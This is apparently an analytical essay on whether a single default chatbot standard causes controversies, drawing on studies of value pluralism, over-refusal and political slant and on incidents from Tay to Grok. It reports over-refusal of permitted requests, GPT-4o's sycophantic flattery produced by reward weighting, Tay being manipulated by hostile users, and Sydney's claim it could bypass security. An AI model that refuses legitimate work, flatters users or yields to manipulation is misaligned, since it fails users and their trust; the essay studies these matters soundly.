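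Better guesses would improve the ratio of wanted to misplaced jokes. If the chatbot misread 1 per cent of conversations, the ratio would be 66 to 1. The company could also tell the chatbot to joke only when it is nearly certain that the user wants comedy. If it then recognised half of the users who want comedy and misread one in a thousand of those who want support, the ratio would be about 333 to 1, but half of the users who want comedy would get no jokes.

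Leibo and colleagues would rather let the user choose which norms apply. They imagine a phone with two apps that run on the same model, one labelled "Tech Support" and the other "Comedy Writing Assistant". Someone who opens the comedy app has accepted a different set of norms, so if they complain about a joke, it is fair to ask why they opened it. This should reduce misreadings but would not end them, because the person who has just been dumped might still have the comedy app open from last week.

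### Where real defaults lie

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that the defaults of real models lean to one side, although the theory suggests that a shared default will lie somewhere in the middle. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. One was a model's ordinary answer, and the researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. For example, one answer to a person struggling with a loss might appeal to their faith, and another might say that healing takes time.

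Zhang and colleagues used two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. In every country, people's choices varied widely, and the typical person was near the middle of both scales. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had another model judge the replies. In English, almost all of the models' scores fell in the corner that is both secular and self-expressive, where they matched only 41 per cent of people's scores. The replies were closer to the taste of one part of the public than to a lowest common denominator, which would have been more balanced. Users who share that taste may not notice that the replies reflect it.

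The result supports a mild form of the third premise. The default suits many people poorly, but a participant who chose the religious answer was not necessarily offended by the secular one. The 41 per cent figure also depends on two broad scales and on answers that the researchers selected for their differences. The language of a message already changes the default a little. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

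The models could express other values when asked. With ordinary sampling, a set of four answers included at least one with traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, on average. When Zhang and colleagues asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60 per cent. Variety also matters in training, because raters can only choose among the answers they see. Standard fine-tuning methods hardly moved a model towards any of the values when they used ordinary sets of answers, but with the more varied sets the retrained model beat the original in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The researchers used varied sets to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so anyone using the data to serve people with different values, an aim called pluralistic alignment, can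 see how raters disagreed as well as their average preference.

Raters also disagree about harm. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher scores than men did for harm both to themselves and to others. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) broke down ratings of AI-generated images by demographic group and also collected separate ratings of offence to the rater and to other people. These two ratings can differ because someone can find a picture harmless and still expect it to upset others. But both studies concern pictures, and people may react differently to a chatbot's words.

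Some disagreements about safety can be resolved with a single standard. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined why language models used as raters disagreed about whether an answer was safe. Some disagreements came from failures to follow the task, such as judging the user's question instead of the answer. Others came from an ambiguous policy, for example on whether a refusal is safe if it explains how to search for the forbidden information. A third group, which included disagreements over factual answers about sex, came from differing values. A clearer policy could resolve the ambiguous cases for everyone, but on the answers about sex it would favour one side's values.

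### When the default is too strict

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting how many it declines. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 32 leading models that found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal. Safer models strongly tended to refuse more harmless requests, as one would expect if companies could make a model safer only by making it more likely to refuse.

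More recent figures suggest they have other options. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests with harmful and benign requests on the same sensitive subjects, in seven languages. The first two columns below are for the model without a system prompt, and the last two are for claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot, whose system prompt adds safety instructions. All figures are percentages.

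| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | Benign requests refused, no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 0.59 | 99.20 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 | 0.09 | 98.54 | 0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 0.00 | 99.53 | 0.34 |

For each model, the system prompt made answers safer but refusals more common. On claude.ai, however, Fable 5.1 gave safer answers than Sonnet 5 and refused less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing unsafe requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals. The trade-off between safety and over-refusal is therefore not fixed, and the old correlation may mostly reflect how companies trained their models at the time.

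A low refusal rate is good only if the model still refuses what it should. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on prompts about biological research, therefore added 15 dangerous prompts that a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the time. A model that answered everything would have a perfect refusal rate of zero on the research prompts but would fail on the dangerous ones.

The figures for Claude also leave out the filters that Anthropic adds in production, which it acknowledges will block some benign uses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of an earlier version, Fable 5, whose filters handed some requests to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, saw this on about 8 per cent of its tasks, and another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety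 fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing no handover in more than 95 per cent of sessions. The figures are compatible because few people ask a chatbot about viruses or software flaws, but a biologist would have found the product far stricter than a novelist would. OpenAI's new cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. The company accepted that this could inconvenience innocent users, and it let them retry on a less capable model.

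These filters target crime and weapons more than rudeness, but they show how a rule meant for a few dangerous users can make the default stricter for everyone. Governments might similarly make chatbots stricter about political speech. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study that found major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders worldwide.

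Refusal rates also leave out some of what annoys people. If a chatbot answers a harmless question but adds a warning about misuse, it has not refused, yet the user may still feel accused. In *I used to love Claude*, the technology journalist Grush (2026) complains that newer versions of Claude often treat his requests as more nefarious than they are. This is one user's impression, but the laboratory figures do not refute it.

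*Blind Refusal* argues that tests define over-refusal too narrowly, because they count a refusal as a mistake only when the request is plainly harmless. Its cases involve breaking rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. For example, a tenant might ask how to get round a landlord's ban on talking to the neighbours about rent. A model that refuses all help with rule-breaking would refuse this, and an ordinary test might count the refusal as correct.

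### Whether a single standard has to be bland

Critics of the third premise can reply that blandness is a fault of crude training, and that a company could train a model to follow one standard that is both careful and useful. OpenAI's work on "safe completions" is good evidence for this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in models trained to either comply or refuse. When o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, was asked for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance, it gave them in full if the request read like an engineering problem, but refused if slightly different wording made the same request sound more sinister. The model inferred the user's intentions from the wording, and that inference determined whether it answered.

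The new method judges the answer instead. In the main stage of training, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product:

r = h × s

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it doesn't help. The model can get a high reward on a risky request by giving general information, or by explaining why it won't go further and suggesting a safe alternative.

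Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. On a sample of about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users, the new version was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about as safe otherwise. One exception was malicious requests for help with crime, where it was slightly less safe, though the researchers think these involved mostly minor harms. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because it offered alternatives where the old version simply refused. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 per cent of the new version's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the old. They found the new version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old one in 30 per cent, and the rest were ties.

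This weakens the claim that a single standard must either refuse too much or allow too much, but the setting still matters. When Yuan and colleagues put the firework question to GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the new method, it withheld the figures and recommended safety codes and the manufacturer's data. That answer suits a stranger, but a licensed pyrotechnician preparing a display still lacks the figures, and a chatbot built for a fireworks company might reasonably supply them.

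Compromise is also harder in matters of taste, because an answer that is only partly a joke suits nobody. A chatbot could, however, give the plain answer and offer to joke about the break-up. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of users want support. If they like this answer as much as the plain one, and the comedy audience ranks it just below the joke, its Borda count is 0.77, against 0.63 for the plain answer and less for the joke, so pooled ratings would select it. If the users who want support found the offer even slightly worse than the plain answer, the plain answer would win again, by 0.73 to 0.67. A single standard can therefore accommodate different users, but only if most of them tolerate being asked.

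### Errors and the attention they get

Even a very good standard will sometimes fail, and the number of failures depends on how many people use the chatbot. If one answer in ten million is bad enough to cause an outcry, a general-purpose chatbot that has a billion conversations a day, with one answer each, will give 100 such answers every day. If the same conversations were divided equally among 1,000 purpose-built chatbots with the same error rate, the total would still be 100 a day, but each chatbot would give a bad answer about once every ten days.

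Separation reduces the number of bad answers only if it lowers their rate. It could do so, for instance, because a chatbot for tax questions has fewer chances to joke about grief, but it might also raise the rate. If just one conversation in a thousand resembled the break-up example, the two-manner chatbot that misreads 5 per cent of them would make 30,000 misplaced jokes a day and 380,000 welcome ones.

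Public controversies depend on how much attention a chatbot gets as well as how often it answers badly. Suppose the press reports one in 1,000 of a famous chatbot's bad answers, but only one in 100,000 of those from little-known chatbots. If the famous chatbot gave 100 bad answers a day, it would be in the news about every ten days. If 1,000 little-known chatbots together gave the same number, they would be in the news about once every three years. A company that split up its chatbot could easily mistake the drop in scandals for an improvement in its answers.

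An obscene answer from a talking toy might get more coverage than the same answer from a general-purpose chatbot, because people expect a company that sells to children to be careful. If all 1,000 chatbots run on the same model, one bad update from its provider could cause an embarrassing fault in many of them on the same day.

Measuring the rate directly would avoid these problems, but errors this rare are hard to find by testing. A company would need to check about 30 million ordinary answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million answers. Tests such as Anthropic's need fewer answers because they use requests that are likely to cause trouble. They can show which of two chatbots handles such requests better, but the company would also need to know how often its users make these requests to predict how often either chatbot will offend.

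## Controversies in which audiences disagreed about the right answer

The argument's fourth premise is that the errors of a single default standard cause the public controversies. The best evidence for this premise should be episodes in which one audience accepted an answer, or the rule behind it, while another was outraged. An episode counts only if the objection came from a difference in norms and a chatbot that knew its audience could have answered better.

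### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini a feature that created images of people, then switched it off three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to depict white people. Critics who called Google "woke" included Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The Indian news agency IANS (2024) quoted his accusation of "racist, anti-civilisational programming".

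Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for instance, probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan apologised and promised extensive testing before the feature came back.

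People disagree about how a chatbot should handle ordinary requests. If someone asks for a picture of "a doctor", some users will dislike a chatbot that always draws a white man, and others will dislike one that varies the doctor's race. But supporters of variety had no reason to defend Gemini's images of Black Nazis, since a person who wants variety among football players can still object to it in the German army of 1943. Gemini also had enough context, because a request for a soldier of that army includes the time and place. A single standard with a sensible exception would have produced a better picture for everybody. The worst images are therefore evidence of poor testing, although the disagreement over ordinary requests probably made the reaction fiercer, because critics could take the mistake as proof of an agenda.

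### Insults to leaders in India and Turkey

Later that month, an Indian journalist drew attention to how Gemini answered when asked whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. According to Arab News' *‘Fascist Modi’ response by Google’s Gemini AI sparks diplomatic row* (2024), Gemini said experts had described some of Modi's policies as fascist, but it gave milder replies to similar questions about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology, said the answer broke Indian law. That same week, Raghavan warned in his post about the images that Gemini might be unreliable on "current events, evolving news or hot-button topics".

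India complained that Gemini treated Modi worse than other leaders, and that it had linked him with fascism at all. Google could address the first complaint by having Gemini answer such questions about every leader in the same way. The second is a dispute over the link itself, which Modi's critics presumably thought fair. A special version for India would not settle it, because the people who disagree most about Modi are Indians, and Google would still have to choose between them.

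The Turkish case looks more favourable to the premise. On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts on X, the social network where it replies to users in public. The authorities said the posts insulted President Erdogan, modern Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that about 50 posts were blocked and describes the order as the first of its kind in the world. Insulting the president is a serious crime in Turkey, while many other countries tolerate even crude abuse of their leaders. In principle, a company could satisfy both audiences by withholding such posts only in Turkey.

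But the posts may have had few defenders anywhere. Insults to Atatürk tend to offend secular Turks and insults to religion offend devout ones, so Grok had probably upset people on both sides of the country's main political divide. Grok was also posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler that week. CNBC's *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts* reports that xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behaviour" and blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot". If the same update caused the Turkish insults, xAI would have wanted to fix them whatever Turkish law said. IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* reports that in September a court ordered a block on Grok's entire X account on grounds of national security and public order, though people in Turkey could still open it when the news came out.

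In both countries the most prominent objector was the state. A minister's anger or a court order is weak evidence of what the public approves of, so a company that fits its chatbot to a country by following official complaints may end up fitting it to the state's views rather than the public's.

### Whose rules apply to criticism of a ruler

Some models already seem to follow the rules of restrictive governments, even for users who live elsewhere. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. It tested ten models with requests, all sent from Australia, for flyers and poems criticising the leaders and governments of ten countries. Five of the countries, including China and Turkey, restrict political speech, and the other five, including Japan and Chile, mostly don't. On average, the models refused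 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about the others. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer for a protest against the King of Thailand and mentioned the Thai laws against insulting the monarch, which do not bind an Australian.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against the leaders of China and Saudi Arabia or the Thai king, but wrote every flyer requested against President Trump or King Charles. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material. Serving the whole world with one model therefore does not make such refusals unavoidable.

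The Board used only a small number of prompts and could not determine the cause. It warns that a model's stated reason for refusing is not a reliable explanation. But if the models were adapting to a setting, they adapted to the wrong one, following the norms of the ruler's country instead of the user's. A company could correct this by ignoring the ruler's country, which would be a simpler standard rather than a more specialised one, but it might then face more court orders like Turkey's.

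Adapting to the user's language can also go wrong. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on how you define "democracy". The researchers attribute such differences to training text that governments have influenced, though they found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to change chatbots' answers. A reader who wanted to know how political scientists classify China learned less from the Chinese reply, though someone might call it tactful.

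### America.gov and Grok's football posts

The clearest case of 2026 is the chatbot on America.gov, which the US government launched on 29 September. The chatbot runs on Gemini and Grok and has the narrow purpose of helping people find federal services. Journalists soon noticed that it contradicted President Trump. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the first day the chatbot said Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. The next morning it refused to answer the election question, replying, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." It still told Lotz's colleague in Arkansas who had won, and by the time the article appeared Lotz was getting the answer again too. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot also continued to debunk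 some of Trump's other claims.

The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. Experts Lotz consulted offered several explanations. The question may be so close to the boundary of what the model treats as political that the answer varies by chance, the two models may handle it differently, or the site may have reused stored replies. Someone may also have changed the instructions to suit the president.

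A chatbot that knew it was speaking for the federal government would still have had trouble deciding how to answer. The electoral vote count is official federal information that the president denies. Most Americans might accept a rule against political commentary on a federal site, but they would disagree about whether an election result counts as commentary. Differences in norms matter less here because Biden won the election regardless of who is asking. Audiences can disagree about whether the chatbot should mention the result, but refusing to answer would not make its reply more accurate for any of them.

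Grok's posts about football disasters in March 2026 caused a different kind of dispute, because the chatbot gave its users what they asked for. Sky Sports describes a trend in which people on X asked Grok for "vulgar" comments, and Grok responded with posts about the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, the 1958 Munich air crash and the death of the Liverpool player Diogo Jota. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible", and Liverpool and Manchester United complained. Sports Illustrated reports that the users had explicitly set out to offend the two clubs' fans, and that X took posts down after the complaints. Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died.

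Grok's joke matched the taste of the person asking, so better information about that person would not have prevented the offence. The reply also needed to suit its public setting. In a private conversation the same joke might have reached only someone who wanted it, but on X the bereaved could read it too. A company could reasonably set a stricter standard for public replies than for private ones. That would be a form of context-specific deployment, but it would give these users less of what they wanted.

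### How Americans judge political slant

These episodes became news because somebody complained, so they don't show how often ordinary people disagree about an answer. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who study American politics, measured this more systematically by having 24 models answer questions on 30 contentious topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 assessments of the answers without knowing which model had written them.

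On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Republicans perceived a stronger slant and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. Respondents perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's. Google's average rating was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, little more than a year after the controversies over Gemini's images and its answer about Modi. Google's models served Americans of both parties, so a company evidently doesn't need a separate chatbot for each party to be rated near neutral.

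The researchers also tested an instruction to be neutral as a remedy, which fits easily into a system prompt. In Harrison's example, about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it because "human life is always valuable", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model instructed to be neutral set out strong arguments on both sides and added that there was no consensus. People found neutral answers less biased and better in quality, and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, who had seen more of it to begin with.

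A second run, in late summer 2025, had similar results, although Grok now seemed the most left-leaning. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers much higher in quality when people had judged them unslanted. Partisans liked answers that leaned their way more than their opponents did, but still preferred unslanted ones.

This last result is weaker than it looks if each person's own verdict decided which answers counted as unslanted. Suppose Democrats call one answer unslanted and give it 8 out of 10, but see a second as Republican propaganda and give it 4, while Republicans judge the two the other way round. Both parties then give 8 to the answers they call unslanted, although no answer pleases both. The experiment with the instruction is better evidence, because the researchers changed the answers and people's opinions improved.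 On political questions, the cautious manner seems able to please people on both sides more than a firm opinion does, although Leibo and colleagues expected it to please nobody.

Newer tests suggest that many models still lean left by default, but the results depend on how testers ask the questions. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published in *The Washington Post* in June 2026, recorded whether models gave the arguments of one side or both. Gemini overwhelmingly presented both sides, while ChatGPT often gave only left-leaning arguments, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of cases and both sides in 57 per cent. But the test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second view, so the figures probably exaggerate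 how one-sided the models are in ordinary use.

*The Post* also tested Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab says it built with "Christian values and conservative principles". Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The word limit may have distorted this result too, but the test suggests that a chatbot built for one political audience can still fail to give that audience the answers it expects.

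### How companies measure even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025. According to Hall, both companies gave their models a structured set of political prompts and had other models score the answers. OpenAI distinguishes five kinds of bias, while Anthropic aims for "even-handedness" and has published its test for others to use. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 also covers the model's ability to present opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. Such tests are easier to repeat with every new model than a survey of thousands of people.

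Hall praises the methods but objects that the companies are evaluating their own models. A model that has absorbed a bias in training may not detect it in another model's answer, and Hall and his co-authors found that models often rated slant differently from the American public. The public may also distrust a good score that a company gives itself. Political pressure makes this more of a problem. Calvert (2026) notes in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement on "ideologically motivated distortions" in chatbots' answers.

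Even-handedness also differs somewhat from what the survey measured. A chatbot that writes equally good essays for and against gun control on request is even-handed, but it could still give a slanted answer, presenting only the case for gun control, when a user asks what to think about it. A company would have to test both kinds of request, and a chatbot that passed both tests could still offend people who think one side of the question deserves no hearing.

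### Disputes that careful wording cannot settle

Careful wording helps when a question leaves room for more than one view, but a request for a ranking allows less flexibility. In 2025, several chatbots put Trump last when given the prompt "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, then sent letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accusing them of spreading "fake news". Bailey thought the chatbots had disregarded historical facts. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* argues that under the traditional understanding of the First Amendment, such a ranking is none of the government's business.

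Any complete ranking of the presidents puts one of them last. A chatbot could instead describe the presidents' records without ranking them, but a user who asked for a ranking might reasonably call this evasive. Separate chatbots for Republicans and Democrats could each give a ranking that their own users liked, but users of one might object if they saw a screenshot of the other's ranking.

Requiring a chatbot to be neutral can also cause an outcry. Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed the answer. As with the images, a rule that works for most requests produced an absurd result when applied to the wrong one. Hall concludes that models need to distinguish questions on which the evidence is overwhelming from those that depend on competing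 values, and admits that this is enormously difficult.

Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together despite disagreements "that cannot be argued away", because people have ways of managing conflict. The neutral answer about the death penalty is an example. It gave both opponents and supporters a reason to think that the chatbot had treated them fairly, even though it did not persuade them to agree. This works only if each side accepts that the other deserves a hearing. Hall warns that a neutral stance may favour the status quo, which can alienate people who want to change it.

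Hall sees some merit in offering models with different political views, because people who can choose feel less coerced, but he worries that they would hear only what they already believe. Choice is easier to defend when an answer mainly affects the person who chose it, as with sexual content for adults. Hall's survey suggests that most people would rather have an unslanted answer than one that favours their side. Even so, many people may prefer a partisan chatbot or be offended by a neutral one. If 98 per cent of 100 million readers accepted an answer, 2 million would not, and far fewer people than that could start a controversy.

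## Controversies over answers that almost everyone condemned

Several of the most notorious chatbot controversies involved answers that hardly anyone in any audience would defend. A company can recognize such an answer as a failure without knowing who the audience is. These controversies are a problem for the argument's fourth premise, which attributes controversies to default standards that suit some users and not others. In most of these episodes, the chatbot was not following its company's standard.

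Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, distinguish three ways a chatbot can do harm. It can produce offensive remarks itself, agree with a user's offensive remarks, or give bad advice in an emergency. Whether the first kind does harm can depend on the audience. For example, a research chatbot called Alana read out a newspaper article saying that Santa Claus was "definitely dead", which is harmless to an adult but upsetting to a small child. The multiple-audience explanation predicts errors like this one. But Dinan and colleagues name the whole category after Tay, whose posts would have been offensive to readers of any age.

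### Tay and its hostile users

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, designed to talk like a 19-year-old woman. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) explains that Tay used people's replies to refine how it talked. Some users set out to make it abusive, and it was soon posting racist remarks and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

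Learning explains only some of Tay's offensive posts. Neowin, a technology news site, reported that users could also tell Tay to repeat their words, and that some of these repeated posts were shockingly hateful. Tay could have published them without having learned anything. Offensive posts then spread without their context, so many readers could not see which ones a user had dictated.

In one sense, Tay adapted too closely to its audience. The people provoking it wanted abusive replies, and they got them because Microsoft had no adequate check on what the chatbot would repeat or learn. Tay needed a way to detect these users' hostile intentions, which even detailed knowledge of how norms vary between communities would not have revealed.

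Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* compares Tay with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft released in China in 2014. Millions of young Chinese exchanged messages with XiaoIce, often when they were heartbroken or had lost a job, and some journalists called it the kinder of the two. This is weak evidence that the same design succeeds or fails depending on its setting, because XiaoIce's users seem to have differed from Tay's mainly in how they treated the chatbot, and there is no reason to think they would have enjoyed Tay's posts. The two chatbots also differed in language, platform and political surroundings, so the comparison cannot show which differences mattered.

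Experiments that Dinan and colleagues review suggest a simpler remedy, a filter that applies the same standard to everyone. One team compared several methods and had the most success with a filter that checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and gave a stock answer if either was offensive. Removing offensive material from the training text may reduce unprompted abuse, but chatbots trained on clean text sometimes still responded to insults with flirtation or insults of their own.

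### Bing, Gemini and long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of people access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney. GeekWire reported that one conversation unsettled Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, so deeply that he couldn't sleep. According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of Sydney's behaviour, the chatbot told Roose that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other. In another conversation, it claimed that it could bypass people's security and privacy without their noticing.

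Microsoft gave two reasons for the chatbot's strange remarks in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also tended to reflect the user's tone, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft's description of the system in *The new Bing* (2023) helps explain both faults. For each reply, the model received the user's latest message, the recent conversation, the company's standing instructions and some search results. As the conversation grew, the instructions made up a smaller share of this text, and the chatbot's own strange remarks became part of the text it had to continue.

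Microsoft's first remedy was to limit chats to 5exchanges per session and 50 per day, each exchange being a question and a reply. It said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 exchanges, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Many users still asked for longer chats. Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that it had introduced the cap because of "a handful of cases". It soon raised the limits to 6 exchanges per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

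Microsoft also admitted that its internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate sessions. By April it had automated part of the testing. One program simulated the user's side of conversations, and GPT-4 labelled the harmful replies using guidelines that Microsoft had refined until the model's labels largely matched people's.

More information about the setting would have helped little, because Microsoft had built the chatbot for a search engine and could tell it so. A declaration of love might please someone who had opened a companion app, but Roose had not opened one. Microsoft soon let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones, which fitted the chatbot to its use in a modest way. The cap dealt with the erratic replies more directly, by keeping the chatbot closer to the job of a search tool. Narrowing what a chatbot does may therefore prevent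 some offensive answers even when differing norms are not the cause.

Gemini caused a similar shock in November 2024, when it told a student who was using it for homework about older people that he was a burden on society and should die. Google called the reply nonsensical and said it had acted to prevent similar ones, but did not explain what had caused it. The conversation was long, as with Bing, but whether its length contributed is a guess. The student's questions made the setting obvious, and the reply was clearly inappropriate for it.

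### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how a user who pretended to have an eating disorder received affirmations celebrating hunger. This fault is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval.

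According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company calculates the reward for each answer in training from several signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how a modest change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the rewards are:

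honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The honest answer gets a higher reward when w is below about 0.43. Above that, training favours flattery, although neither signal's score for either answer has changed.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction. Two days after the release it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking launches over personality and behaviour problems even when the metrics are good.

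OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, sounds like the multiple-audience argument. It pointed out that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week and that "a single default can't capture every preference", and it promised a choice of several default personalities. This explanation has some merit, because people differ in how much encouragement they like. But the most serious complaint was that ChatGPT praised dangerous ideas. A person with an eating disorder needs to hear the truth whichever personality they have chosen, and they might choose the most agreeable one.

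The episode also complicates Browning and LeCun's view that chatbots misbehave because they have no stake in approval. After OpenAI gave users' approval more influence over the model, the model's behaviour got worse. People often approve of a flattering answer when they receive it, and object only when they see what the chatbot tells others or notice that it praises everything.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

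On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about a campaign to exterminate white South Africans. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without permission, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust, and xAI did not make clear whether the same edit was the cause.

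xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, as IT-Online reported. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* adds that the company promised constant monitoring, extra checks when staff change the code, and measures to stop them from editing the prompt without approval. These remedies fit the fault. Someone who believed the conspiracy theory would still have had no use for it in an answer to an unrelated question, so knowledge of the user's politics was beside the point. The episode does show a danger of serving everyone with one set of instructions, which is that a single bad edit reaches every user at once.

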